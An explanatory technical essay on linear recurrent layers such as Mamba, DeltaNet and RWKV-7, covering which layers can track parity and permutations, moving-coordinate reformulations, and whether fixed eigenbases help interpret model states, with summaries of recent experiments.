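Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network can count modulo $m$, when $m$ is not a power of two (three, for example), only if some product of transitions has an eigenvalue that is not real. In a one-layer network, a single transition must have such an eigenvalue. This is because a real eigenvalue can make the state alternate between two values but cannot make it cycle through three.

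The table below shows what a single layer can track in sequences of any length with a finite set of states, if the layer can switch off decay completely and $\beta$ can reach the end of its range.

| Layer | Transitions commute | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Swaps of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | yes | no | no | no |
| Mamba with entries from −1 to 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mamba-3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
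| DeltaNet, β up to 1 | no | no | no | no |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | no | yes | no | yes |

DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 cannot count modulo 3 in one layer because a run of identical tokens applies the same symmetric matrix each time, and symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues. A second key per token, as in DeltaProduct, removes this limit because two reflections make a rotation. Adding a second layer also removes it.

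Most large models with delta-rule layers use the narrow range. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear all do, while their own 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid uses the wide one. The transitions in the Qwen and Kimi models therefore depend on order but cannot swap two values.

### What products of reflections can track

The shell game is a small case of a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for how each input symbol changes them. Grazzi and colleagues prove that one layer with finite precision can simulate every automaton whose symbols only permute its states, if the layer's transitions are products of enough reflections. A symbol that moves $k$ states needs at most $k - 1$ reflections. A swap moves two states, so DeltaNet's single reflection per token is enough. Shifting three objects in a circle takes two reflections, which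 DeltaProduct can apply at one token and DeltaNet can spread over two tokens.

Other automata also have symbols that send different states to the same state, as a reset button does. With several layers, products of DeltaNet matrices whose eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1 can simulate these automata too, so they can recognize every *regular language*. A regular language is any set of strings that a finite automaton can distinguish from all other strings. Simulating an automaton with $q$ states this way may require $q$ factors per token and as many as $2^q$ layers, though Grazzi and colleagues conjecture that far fewer layers would be enough.

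*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that four layers of either RWKV-7 or DeltaNet are enough to recognize every regular language, and also to simulate automata that compute a number instead of a yes or no. The proof extends a construction from the RWKV-7 paper. The first three layers break each of the automaton's matrices into factors of the form that the architecture allows, and the fourth multiplies the factors. The proof uses exact fractions, whose length may grow with the text, and puts no limits on the ranges of the decays and write strengths.

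The released RWKV-7 models do have such limits. None of their transitions has an eigenvalue below $-0.455$, so ten identical tokens shrink any mode with a negative eigenvalue to less than a thousandth of its original size. By the reasoning in Grazzi and colleagues' proof, these models cannot track parity on a long enough run of 1s.

Stacking layers whose transitions commute helps with some order-dependent tasks. For example, two layers with complex diagonal transitions can in principle track the positions of three cups as they are swapped. The first layer tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the second rotates by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on the first layer's output. This kind of decomposition exists for three or four objects but not for five.

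If an unproved conjecture holds, no fixed number of Mamba layers can track permutations of five objects at every input length. Merrill and colleagues build on an earlier result by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal that a fixed number of Mamba layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve. The result assumes that the number of digits in the network's numbers grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text, and the same limit applies to transformers. Tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and lets circuit depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. The conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, is that the two classes differ, which would put this problem outside TC⁰.

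Order-dependent transitions slow parallel computation only slightly, at least in theory. Merrill and colleagues estimate that, for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the circuits for any layer with a linear recurrence are at most about three times as deep as those for problems in NC¹.

### Experiments on state tracking

Experiments by Grazzi and colleagues support the distinction between order dependence and reflections. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256, scaling accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. On parity, widening the eigenvalue range to $[-1, 1]$ raised Mamba's best score from 0.00 to 1.00 and DeltaNet's from 0.02 to 1.00. On modular arithmetic without brackets, the same change raised Mamba's best score only from 0.10 to 0.24, but raised DeltaNet's from 0.31 to 0.97.

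They also trained models on series of 32 swaps of five objects. One layer of DeltaNet with the wide range learned the task completely. Five layers with the narrow range failed on sequences slightly longer than those in training, and Mamba did poorly with either range. When each token was an arbitrary permutation of the five objects, which can require four reflections, no model could track whole sequences correctly up to length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let five layers of wide-range DeltaNet track sequences of up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

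*Gated DeltaNet-2* contains a more direct comparison, because it changes only the range. The models were trained on sequences of 128 arbitrary permutations of three objects and tested on sequences of 512. Guessing gives 16.7 per cent on this task. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 18.3 per cent with the narrow range and 74.2 per cent with the wide range. With the wide range, KDA scored 52.4 per cent and Gated DeltaNet 45.0. Mamba-3, whose rotations commute, scored 29.1 per cent. It therefore did better than the narrow-range Gated DeltaNet-2, which has non-commuting transitions but no reflections. On five objects, where guessing gives 0.8 per cent, the best model reached only 2.8. This is probably partly because the models apply at most one reflection per token in each layer.

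The RWKV-7 evidence comes from a test that required models to multiply a list of $3 \times 3$ matrices in order. Merrill and colleagues trained the models on lists of up to 100 matrices and tested them on lists of up to 300. In the version with modular arithmetic, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet were almost perfect up to 100 matrices and declined moderately after that. Mamba and a transformer did poorly even at the lengths they had trained on.

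A model that can represent the right updates may still fail to track them over long sequences. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained models on sequences of up to 60 permutations and recorded the longest test length at which accuracy stayed at 90 per cent or more. On permutations of three objects, Mamba never learned the task, and Mamba-3 reached only the training length of 60, with two layers. Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 each needed two layers to reach 200, while gated DeltaProduct reached 400 with one. Mamba with negative entries reached 100 with one layer, possibly through a drifting number like the one above. Two older kinds of recurrent network, whose updates are not linear in the state, reached 1,000, the longest length tested, on every task.

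Chung and colleagues explain the gap with an argument about errors. Some series of swaps restore every arrangement, such as the same swap done twice. In a layer that tracks perfectly, such a series must return each of the six states to itself. The combined update is linear apart from a constant, so it must also preserve every difference between two states. A small error that pushes the state from one arrangement towards another is a combination of these differences, so the update preserves the error too. New errors from rounding and imperfect training then add to the old ones until the states for different arrangements become indistinguishable. The argument applies to both commuting and non-commuting layers. A nonlinear update can pull nearby states back to the correct one, which is how the older networks can stay accurate.

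The permutation tests above give the model the correct state after each update during training, which ordinary text does not. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) therefore turned the task into Python sessions. Commands permute five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. The model only has to predict the next token. They trained DeltaNets and a transformer, each with roughly 270 million parameters, in four stages of 15,000 sessions. Sessions grew from 8 commands with a print after each one in the first stage to 64 commands with a print after every eighth in the last.

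In tests with 128 commands and a print after every sixteenth command, only DeltaNet with the wide range tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. Each command was an arbitrary permutation that takes many tokens to write out, so the layer can apply several reflections per command. Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters, learned swaps only when prints were frequent, and it did not learn arbitrary permutations.

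Siems and colleagues also identify a weakness that better transitions do not fix. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a hidden random number is below one half. The model must then keep a probability for each possible arrangement. After a print statement, it must drop the arrangements inconsistent with the output and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A linear recurrence cannot do this rescaling, because it requires dividing by a number computed from the state. In their example, each round of a random swap and a print halves some of the remaining content, which leaves less than a millionth after 20 rounds. They prove this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but others may exist.

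The wide range makes little difference on ordinary text. For DeltaNets with 340 million parameters, Grazzi and colleagues report a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 24.54 with the wide range and 24.68 with the narrow range. Perplexity on code and mathematics improved somewhat more clearly. At 1.3 billion parameters, *Gated DeltaNet-2* found the wide range neutral for both language modelling and retrieval. Olmo Hybrid matched a similar transformer on a broad knowledge test after 49 per cent fewer training tokens, but that comparison changes the whole layer type, so it does not isolate the effect of the range of $\beta$.

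### Coordinates that follow the text

One objection is that the contrast between fixed and token-dependent eigenvectors only reflects our choice of coordinates. Up to this point, a change of coordinates has meant one matrix $Q$ for all texts and positions. Rochau proves that if the coordinates may instead depend on the tokens read so far, every layer with invertible transitions has an equivalent form in which every transition is the identity. The identity is diagonal in any basis, so this form seems to remove the difference between Mamba and DeltaNet.

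The construction uses the product of all transitions up to token $t$,

$$\Pi_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad \tilde h_t = \Pi_t^{-1} h_t .$$

Substituting $h_t = \Pi_t \tilde h_t$ into the recurrence and using $\Pi_t = A_t \Pi_{t-1}$ gives

$$\tilde h_t = \tilde h_{t-1} + \Pi_t^{-1} b_t, \qquad y_t = (C_t \Pi_t)\, \tilde h_t .$$

In these coordinates, the state is a running sum of transformed writes, with no decay or mixing, and the outputs are unchanged.

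Take a DeltaNet column with $\beta = 0.5$ for two tokens, whose keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$. The transitions are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

and so

$$\Pi_2 = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.375 & -0.25 \\ -0.125 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

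If both tokens store the value 2, their writes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$. Starting from an empty state, the ordinary recurrence gives $(1, 0)$ after the first token and $(0.75, -0.25) + (0.707, 0.707) = (1.457, 0.457)$ after the second. In the moving coordinates, the writes are $\Pi_1^{-1}(1, 0) = (2, 0)$ and $\Pi_2^{-1}(0.707, 0.707) = (2.828, 1.414)$, and the state is their sum, $(4.828, 1.414)$. Multiplying this sum by $\Pi_2$ gives $(1.457, 0.457)$, the same state as the ordinary recurrence.

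### Where the history goes

The moving coordinates simplify the transitions by making the writes and reads depend on earlier tokens. In the original layer, the second token's write depends only on that token. In the moving coordinates, it is $(2.828, 1.414)$ after the first token, but it would have been $(1.414, 1.414)$ if the same token had come first. Similarly, a query of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.375, -0.25)$ after the two tokens in the order above and $(0.375, -0.125)$ after the opposite order. Computing these writes and reads requires $\Pi_t$, which depends on every token so far and on their order.

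In the shell game, for example, the moving basis simplifies little. The swaps involve no writes, so the state in the moving coordinates stays at the starting arrangement $(a, b, c)$. The effect of the swaps is entirely in $\Pi_t$, and computing $\Pi_t$ means multiplying the swaps in order, which is the original task.

Rochau shows that any moving basis that makes all the transitions diagonal must equal the ordered product $\Pi_t$ multiplied on the right by a fixed matrix and an invertible diagonal matrix. Choosing a different moving basis therefore does not avoid the ordered product.

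The construction also requires every transition to be invertible. At $\beta = 1$, DeltaNet completely erases the content along its key. Two states that differed only in that content become equal, so the transition has no inverse. The sigmoid in a standard DeltaNet never reaches 1, but low-precision arithmetic can round it to 1.

Even when the inverse exists, it soon becomes too numerically unstable to use. If the two tokens in the example keep alternating, each pair multiplies the old state by $\Pi_2$, which has eigenvalues of about 0.82 and 0.30. The ratio between the most and least preserved directions therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 per pair. It exceeds $10^7$, roughly the limit of 32-bit precision, after 17 pairs and $10^{21}$ after 50. In the moving coordinates, the writes become enormous and the reads must cancel them almost exactly. Reflections with $\beta = 2$ avoid this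 problem because they preserve all lengths, but they leave the whole task in $\Pi_t$, as in the shell game.

Fast implementations use moving coordinates, but only for the part of the transition that commutes. The training algorithm in *Gated DeltaNet-2* splits the text into short chunks. Within each chunk, it divides every coordinate of the state by its accumulated decay and adjusts the keys to compensate. This removes the diagonal decays from the recurrence but leaves the rank-one changes, so the algorithm has to solve a small system of equations to account for their order.

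### Why the same step is easy in Mamba-3

Mamba-3's implementation makes a similar change of coordinates over the whole text, and there it works well. Each pair of coordinates in the state turns by an angle $\varphi_t$ at token $t$ and shrinks by a factor $\rho_t$. Let $\Theta_t = \varphi_1 + \dots + \varphi_t$ be the total angle so far and $R(\Theta_t)$ the rotation by that angle. If the layer stores $\tilde h_t = R(-\Theta_t)\, h_t$ for the pair, the recurrence becomes

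$$\tilde h_t = \rho_t\, \tilde h_{t-1} + R(-\Theta_t)\, b_t .$$

The layer then rotates by $\Theta_t$ when it reads. The rotations now happen in the writes and reads, and the transitions contain only the decay.

This too makes the writes depend on the whole prefix, as Rochau points out, but it has the advantage over DeltaNet that a running sum is enough to summarize the prefix. The angles add up to the same total in any order, so the layer needs to keep only one total per pair of coordinates. For a state column with 128 coordinates, that is at most 64 numbers, whereas DeltaNet's $\Pi_t$ is a matrix with 16,384 entries whose factors the layer must multiply in the right order. Rotations are always invertible and preserve lengths, so the change of coordinates remains accurate on long texts. The decay can be arbitrarily strong because the construction never has to undo it.

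When token $t$ reads what an earlier token $s$ wrote, only the difference $\Theta_t - \Theta_s$ matters. Many transformers represent position the same way, but their angle depends only on the distance between the two tokens, while in Mamba-3 it also depends on which tokens lie between them.

### The claim that survives

Rochau proves that, with a moving basis, a diagonal recurrence can always produce the same outputs as a layer with invertible transitions, provided its write and read maps may be arbitrary functions of the whole prefix. Non-commuting transition matrices alone therefore do not rule out an equivalent diagonal recurrence. This does not contradict the theorems on state tracking, which concern layers that compute their writes and reads from the current token, or from the output of the layer below, by fixed and fairly simple formulas.

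With that restriction, the difference appears in the outputs, whatever coordinates are used. Suppose an earlier token left one unit of content in the second coordinate of the state, and the two tokens from the example follow. That unit contributes $-0.25$ to the output for the query $(1, 0)$ if the key $(1, 0)$ comes first, and $-0.125$ if it comes second. In a layer with diagonal transitions whose coefficients depend only on the current token, the contribution would be the same in both orders. Rochau uses swaps of this kind to test whether a layer's behaviour could come from such independent modes.

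The statement about fixed bases is also unaffected, because it concerns a single change of coordinates for every text and position. In moving coordinates, the entries of the state never mix, but working out what they contribute to the output requires $\Pi_t$, a matrix that differs from text to text.

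## What a fixed eigenbasis gives an interpreter

A researcher who reads a Mamba state one mode at a time relies on five premises:

1. Modes evolve independently of each other.
2. A mode is the same direction in the state at every token.
3. Each mode has its own memory length.
4. The eigenbasis is unique, apart from the order and scale of its vectors.
5. Each mode carries content that a person can name.

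Mamba's transition formula guarantees independence, fixed directions and separate memory lengths. The eigenbasis is unique only if the decay rates within a channel also differ. Whether people can name the content is an empirical question, and so far there is little evidence that they can.

### What the algebra guarantees

Two modes of a channel can store nearly the same thing even though they evolve independently, because all 16 modes receive the same input number $u_t$, each scaled by its own entry of $B_t$. If $B_t$ were constant, the modes would hold weighted sums of the same past inputs and would differ only in how quickly they discount old ones.

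The memory length of a mode is fixed only in the channel's internal time. Modes with decay rates $-1$ and $-4$ lose half their content in 0.69 and 0.17 units of that time, which is about 7 and 1.7 tokens at a step size of 0.1, and about 69 and 17 tokens at 0.01. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) distinguishes the decay rates that Mamba learns from the effective rates during a text, which can be much slower when the steps are small. An interpreter can say that the first mode's memory always lasts four times as long as the second's, but not how many tokens either lasts.

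The eigenbasis is not unique when two modes decay at the same rate. Suppose a token writes $(1,1)$ into two such modes and a later token reads them with weights $(1,1)$. If we ignore the shared decay, each mode contributes 1 to the output. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the write and the read both become $(1.41, 0)$, so one mode contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing. Both descriptions are correct, and the transition does not determine which one to use.

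Exact ties between decay rates are unlikely after training, but near ties cause almost the same problem. With decay rates of $-1$ and $-1.01$, the direction $(1,1)$ is not an eigenvector, but after 10 units of internal time it has turned by only 3 degrees, and less than a ten-thousandth of the content is left.

The scale of a mode is arbitrary even when no eigenvalues are tied. A layer that stored a mode at ten times the size and read it with a tenth of the weight would produce the same outputs. The size of a state coordinate means nothing by itself, so the quantity to examine is the mode's contribution to the output.

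### One token's contribution, mode by mode

Take one channel of a Mamba layer. Let $\lambda_n$ be the decay rate of mode $n$ and $T_t$ the channel's total internal time up to token $t$. Unrolling the recurrence gives the amount that token $s$ contributes to the channel's output at token $t$:

$$y_{t \leftarrow s} = \sum_{n=1}^{16} \underbrace{C_{t,n}}_{\text{read}} \cdot \underbrace{e^{\lambda_n (T_t - T_s)}}_{\text{decay}} \cdot \underbrace{\Delta_s B_{s,n} u_s}_{\text{write}} .$$

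For example, suppose a channel has two modes with rates $-1$ and $-4$, and 0.7 units of time pass between the two tokens. If the write is $(1, 3)$ and the read is $(0.5, 2)$, the slow mode contributes $0.5 \cdot 0.497 \cdot 1 = 0.25$ and the fast mode contributes $2 \cdot 0.061 \cdot 3 = 0.36$. The fast mode contributes more even though it has lost 94 per cent of its content.

The corresponding expression for DeltaNet is

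$$o_{t \leftarrow s} = \big(q_t^\top R_{t,s}\, k_s\big)\, \beta_s v_s, \qquad R_{t,s} = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) \cdots \big(I - \beta_{s+1} k_{s+1} k_{s+1}^\top\big).$$

The matrix $R_{t,s}$ stands between the read and the write, and it is not diagonal in any basis that also works for other pairs of tokens. With one later token $r$, the number in brackets is

$$q_t^\top k_s - \beta_r\, (q_t^\top k_r)(k_r^\top k_s).$$

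The second term passes through the key of token $r$. Each further token doubles the number of terms, so ten later tokens give 1,024. The expression can also be expanded over coordinates, but with 128-dimensional keys that takes 16,384 terms instead of 128, because each pair of a coordinate written to and a coordinate read from needs its own term. The total is still exact, and token-to-token attribution relies on that.

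Rochau proves that the contributions of a layer with a fixed eigenbasis always take the form of the sum over modes, provided the reads are linear and the layer computes its transitions, writes and reads from the current token by the same formulas at every step. Conversely, every sum of this form gives the contributions of such a layer.

With a fixed eigenbasis, a stored pattern changes predictably. Suppose a researcher knows what pattern a fact leaves across the 16 modes right after the model processes it. The pattern then fades unevenly, and most of what remains later is in the modes that decay slowly. The researcher can correct for this using only the elapsed time in each channel. In DeltaNet, the same correction requires all the keys and write strengths since then, in order.

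Even when a state splits exactly into modes, a single mode may not have a meaning of its own. Suppose a channel always writes 1 into both modes of the example and reads them with weights 1 and $-1$. Its response to an input that arrived $\tau$ units of time ago is $e^{-\tau} - e^{-4\tau}$, which is zero for an input that has just arrived, rises to 0.47 at $\tau = 0.46$ and then fades. The channel therefore responds most strongly to what happened a moment ago, while each mode alone responds most strongly to the newest input.

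### Which modes a trained Mamba uses

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, used the split to measure how much each mode matters. Let $m_{t,n}$ be the total contribution of mode $n$ to a channel's output at token $t$. If one removes a set $D$ of modes, the squared error over a stretch of text is exactly

$$\sum_{i \in D} \sum_{j \in D} \sum_t m_{t,i}\, m_{t,j} .$$

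The terms with $i \neq j$ account for modes that reinforce or cancel each other, so a single pass through the text is enough to calculate how much removing any set of modes would change a channel's output. Bhattacharya checked the formula by removing modes from running models in 4,464 configurations, and the typical deviation was about one part in a million. The formula covers only one layer's output. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so finding the effect on the model's predictions still requires running the model with the modes removed.

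The measurements cover Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and two Mamba-2 models. They use 1,024-token passages of prose, code and technical text. In the first and last layers of the Mamba and Falcon-Mamba models, about two of a channel's 16 modes account for most of its output, while in some of the middle layers five to eight do.

The modes that contribute most to the output vary with the text. Bhattacharya kept 8 of the 16 modes in each channel, choosing either the 8 that were strongest on a separate set of passages or the 8 strongest in the passage under test. Choosing by the passage under test cut the error roughly in half in the most affected layer of each model. In layers 14 to 17 of the smallest model, the error was typically 0.70 times the error from the other choice. A ratio of 1 would mean that the same modes matter in every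 passage.

To find the cause, Bhattacharya replaced one token-dependent quantity at a time with its average over all the texts. Fixing the write vector $B_t$ raised the ratio from 0.70 to 0.96, which removed most of the variation. Fixing the read vector $C_t$ raised it to 0.84, and fixing the step size $\Delta_t$ raised it only to 0.72. The small effect of the step size makes sense, because all modes of a channel share it. The token affects mainly through $B_t$ which modes receive new content, and a fixed eigenbasis does not restrict $B_t$.

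The modes a channel uses most do vary with the text, but only moderately. Bhattacharya's overlap figures for the smallest model imply that about 6.6 of a channel's 8 strongest modes are the same between two kinds of text, compared with about 7.0 between two halves of the same passage. The slow modes, which have the longest memory and carry the most energy, are the ones an interpreter would most like to label, but their use depends most on context.

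This alone is not evidence against nameable modes, since a mode that meant "this text is code" would also matter only in code. A simple classifier could use the modes' energies to distinguish prose, code and technical text in 99.7 per cent of cases, although these are easy to tell apart. But modes do not seem to divide by kind of text. Choosing one set of modes for each kind achieved only 2 to 6 per cent of the improvement from choosing a set for each passage. Choosing a set from the first half of a passage and testing it on the second half achieved only 18 to 26 per cent of that improvement, because the important modes change within a few hundred tokens.

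### Whether people can name the content

Bhattacharya measured how much each mode contributes but did not examine what it represents. No published study seems to have assigned meanings to individual modes of a trained language model, so the evidence on assigning them comes from studies in which researchers read the state in other ways.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. They trained small models on prompts that list pairs of symbols and then give one symbol, whose partner the model must produce. They analysed a one-layer Mamba without gates or nonlinearities and with the identity as its transition. Its state looked random when plotted. They then multiplied the state on one side by the weights that turn symbols into queries and on the other by the weights that turn outputs into symbols, which produced a table over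 the whole vocabulary in which the stored pairs stood out clearly. This amounts to querying the state with every symbol and noting which symbol comes back.

The state looked random because the model compresses. It maps each symbol to a short vector, in such a way that different symbols get nearly perpendicular vectors, and stores a pair as the product of the two vectors. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table. For a single question about one of $F$ stored pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, they derive a success probability of about

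$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $N$ the number of modes per channel and $D$ the length of the symbol vectors. With $V = 1{,}024$, $F = 16$, $N = 16$ and $D = 64$, this is 97 per cent. The part of the state that holds the answers then has 1,024 numbers, whereas an uncompressed table would need about a million. Every pair generally changes all 1,024 numbers, and every number holds a piece of all 16 pairs, so no single number stands for a fact.

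This result is only weak evidence against reading Mamba by modes. The model's transition was the identity, which makes every direction an eigenvector, so nothing in the transition favored aligning facts with particular axes. Unequal decay rates might change that. Koren and colleagues found that full Mamba models follow the same recall curve with a different constant, which suggests similar compression, but they did not decode the states of those models. A full Mamba could also spread a fact across modes, because each token writes to all 16 modes of every channel in the proportions given by $B_t$, whose entries are rarely exactly zero. Koren and colleagues' decoding method does not use the modes and would give the same table in any coordinates.

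In pretrained models, the raw state is hard to use. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that the states of Mamba-130M did not work reliably as sentence representations on five benchmarks. The average cosine similarity between the states for 1,000 pairs of inputs was 0.9999. The paper attributes this to the decay and to the shared map that produces $B_t$, which together accumulate writes in one dominant direction. Raw coordinate values therefore look almost the same for every text, although the rest of the state may still be informative. Bhattacharya's classifier avoided this problem by using contributions to the output, which include the reads.

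*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains networks to reconstruct the input from the whole state. This shows which tokens a layer forgets, but not which modes held them.

Steering experiments, which change parts of the model and measure the effect, may offer more direct evidence. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Mamba's activations that vary strongly as the step size changes how the state updates. Multiplying these by 2 or 5 while the model ran improved performance by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual tasks. Ablating such parts raised perplexity on nine types of factual statement by factors of 1.5 to 5.7.

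However, these "subspaces" do not appear to be modes. In Mamba-130M the method selected 668 out of 768, and 768 is the width of the model's embedding, while a single layer's state has 24,576 modes (16 in each of 1,536 channels). Selecting 87 per cent of the candidates also does little to locate a particular fact. The experiments show that scaling activations can help a model, but not that any mode has a role that can be named.

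Step sizes are easier to interpret than modes. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) fed the model repeating sequences and found that slower repetition produced larger steps, and therefore faster forgetting, especially in deeper layers. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* compared step sizes with the time that 181 people spent on each word of ten stories. In the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, step sizes explained 22 per cent of the variation in reading times, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-2 surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is. On a second dataset, based on eye tracking, the best layer explained only 4 per cent.

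The reading-time study also suggests rough roles for some layers. In many layers, steps are largest at the start of a sentence, where the layer discards more of its old content. Layers 16 and 17 of Mamba-130M mostly lack this pattern, and more of their modes decay slowly. When the researchers disabled layer 17, the model could no longer recall a six-digit number from the start of a 600-token text. Both layers fall in the range where Bhattacharya found that the important modes vary most, though nobody has tested whether the two findings are connected. Both step-size studies average the steps over all channels, and each channel's step size applies to all of its modes, so the studies can suggest when a layer discards old content but not what any one mode stores.

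Whether a state's coordinates have clear meanings is separate from whether they evolve independently. HiPPO, an older framework from which Mamba descends, summarizes a signal's past by fitting polynomials to it. The first coordinate of its state is a weighted average of the past, the second measures the trend, and later ones capture finer detail. These coordinates influence each other because the transition matrix is not diagonal in them. Mamba initializes its decay rates to the eigenvalues of one HiPPO matrix, $-1$ to $-16$, but drops the polynomial coordinates that gave those numbers a meaning.

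In *HiPPO Zoo*, Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026) extend this design and describe the states of modern state space models as opaque by comparison. In one variant, a learned number speeds up or slows down the whole system, much as the step size does in Mamba. They trained this variant to copy certain tokens and ignore distractors, and the learned number rose at the tokens to be copied and stayed low at the others. Because the coordinates have known meanings, they could also plot which parts of the past the memory covered at each moment.

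### Eigenbasis and privileged basis in four layers

An interpreter may have reason to start with particular axes even if a mode has no obvious meaning. A privileged basis can provide that reason even if it isn't an eigenbasis. The table shows whether the axes in which each layer stores its state form a privileged basis, and whether they form an eigenbasis. For the matrix states, these axes are the coordinates of the key.

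| Layer | Are the axes a fixed eigenbasis? | Does the transition favour the axes? | Do other operations favour the axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | yes, and the only one if decay rates differ | yes, through unequal decay | no |
| Mamba-2 | yes, but so is every other basis | no | yes, convolution and SiLU on $B_t$ and $C_t$ |
| DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet | no | no | yes, convolution and SiLU on keys and queries |
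| RWKV-7 | no | yes, through decays and learning rates | yes, scaling of each key coordinate |

In Mamba-1, the two properties coincide. Information that the model needs for a long time is better stored in slow modes, which lie along axes. This favors placing long-lived features on certain axes, but it doesn't favor limiting each axis to one feature.

Mamba-2's transition does not favor the stored axes, but the released code does, because it passes $B_t$ and $C_t$ through a short convolution and SiLU. Bhattacharya found that the important coordinates vary with the text in Mamba-2 as well. That result depends on the stored axes, since rotating them would divide the same outputs differently among the coordinates.

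Mamba-3's transition rotates content within fixed planes, each spanned by a pair of coordinates, so a label for a direction is valid only together with the angle accumulated since the content was written. Liang and Song set the rotation angles to zero in groups of layers of pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy changed little on factual relations but fell substantially on a task where the model must predict a word from the preceding passage. The angles therefore matter most when the model uses information from its context, which is also what an interpreter would look for in the state.

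In DeltaNet, the convolution and SiLU may align keys with the axes, but the recurrence still moves content between axes whenever a later key has components along several of them.

RWKV-7's decays, learning rates and key scaling all act on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions. But an axis is an eigenvector at a given token only if the removal key is zero in that coordinate or lies entirely along that axis. In the earlier example of perpendicular removal keys, the first token turns one unit of content on the first axis into 0.72 on that axis and $-0.24$ on the second. So although these mechanisms may favor starting a feature on an axis of RWKV-7's state, the next token can still spread it to other axes.

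## How states without a fixed eigenbasis are interpreted

Researchers who study DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet or RWKV-7 cannot follow modes from token to token, so they follow pairs of tokens, single writes, or the keys and write strengths. One property of matrix states helps them. After token $s$ writes $\beta_s k_s v_s^\top$, every later transition multiplies this entry from the left, so by token $t$ it has become

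$$\beta_s\,\big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, k_s\big)\, v_s^\top .$$

Even when the transitions don't commute, they change only the key side of an entry, which determines where in the state the value is stored and how strongly. They don't change the value. Suppose a token stores the value $(2,1)$ at the key $(0,1)$, and a later token has the key $(0.707, 0.707)$ with write strength 1. The key side becomes $(-0.5, 0.5)$, but the value is still $(2,1)$. Entries from different tokens still add up in the same state, however, and a value vector may not be interpretable to a person.

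### Attention matrices hidden in recurrent layers

Attention in a transformer produces a table of weights that shows how strongly each token reads each earlier one. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived such a table for Mamba by unrolling the recurrence. In one channel, the weight of token $s$ in the output at token $t$ is

$$C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, \Delta_s B_s ,$$

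which is the mode-by-mode sum given earlier without the input number $u_s$. Because the matrices are diagonal, each channel's table is a sum of 16 tables, one per mode. A single layer of Mamba-130M has 24,576 of them, far too many to inspect. Ali and colleagues therefore average the tables over all channels, add the identity matrix to account for the connection that bypasses the layer, and multiply the results across layers. This procedure, called attention rollout, comes from work on transformers. It yields one relevance score per input token and discards the separate modes, so even in Mamba this method makes no use of the fixed eigenbasis.

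A Mamba block also contains a short convolution, an activation function and a gate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes them by writing each as a matrix that multiplies the table. The gate, for example, becomes a diagonal matrix with one number per token. Wolf and colleagues tested the method on image models by checking whether the relevance scores picked out the object in a picture. The scores classified 79.6 per cent of pixels correctly when the table covered the whole block, and 72.4 per cent when it covered only the recurrence. The paper treats Mamba-2, Griffin and an early version of RWKV in the same way. All of these have recurrences in which each coordinate decays separately.

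The construction doesn't depend on that, however. In the expression for DeltaNet given earlier, the weight of token $s$ in the output at token $t$ is $(q_t^\top A_t \cdots A_{s+1} k_s)\,\beta_s$. The same weight applies to every coordinate of $v_s$, because all columns of the state evolve by the same transitions. DeltaNet therefore has one table of weights per head, rather than one per channel as in Mamba. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) writes the output of RWKV-7 as a sum of the same form, with RWKV-7's transitions in the product.

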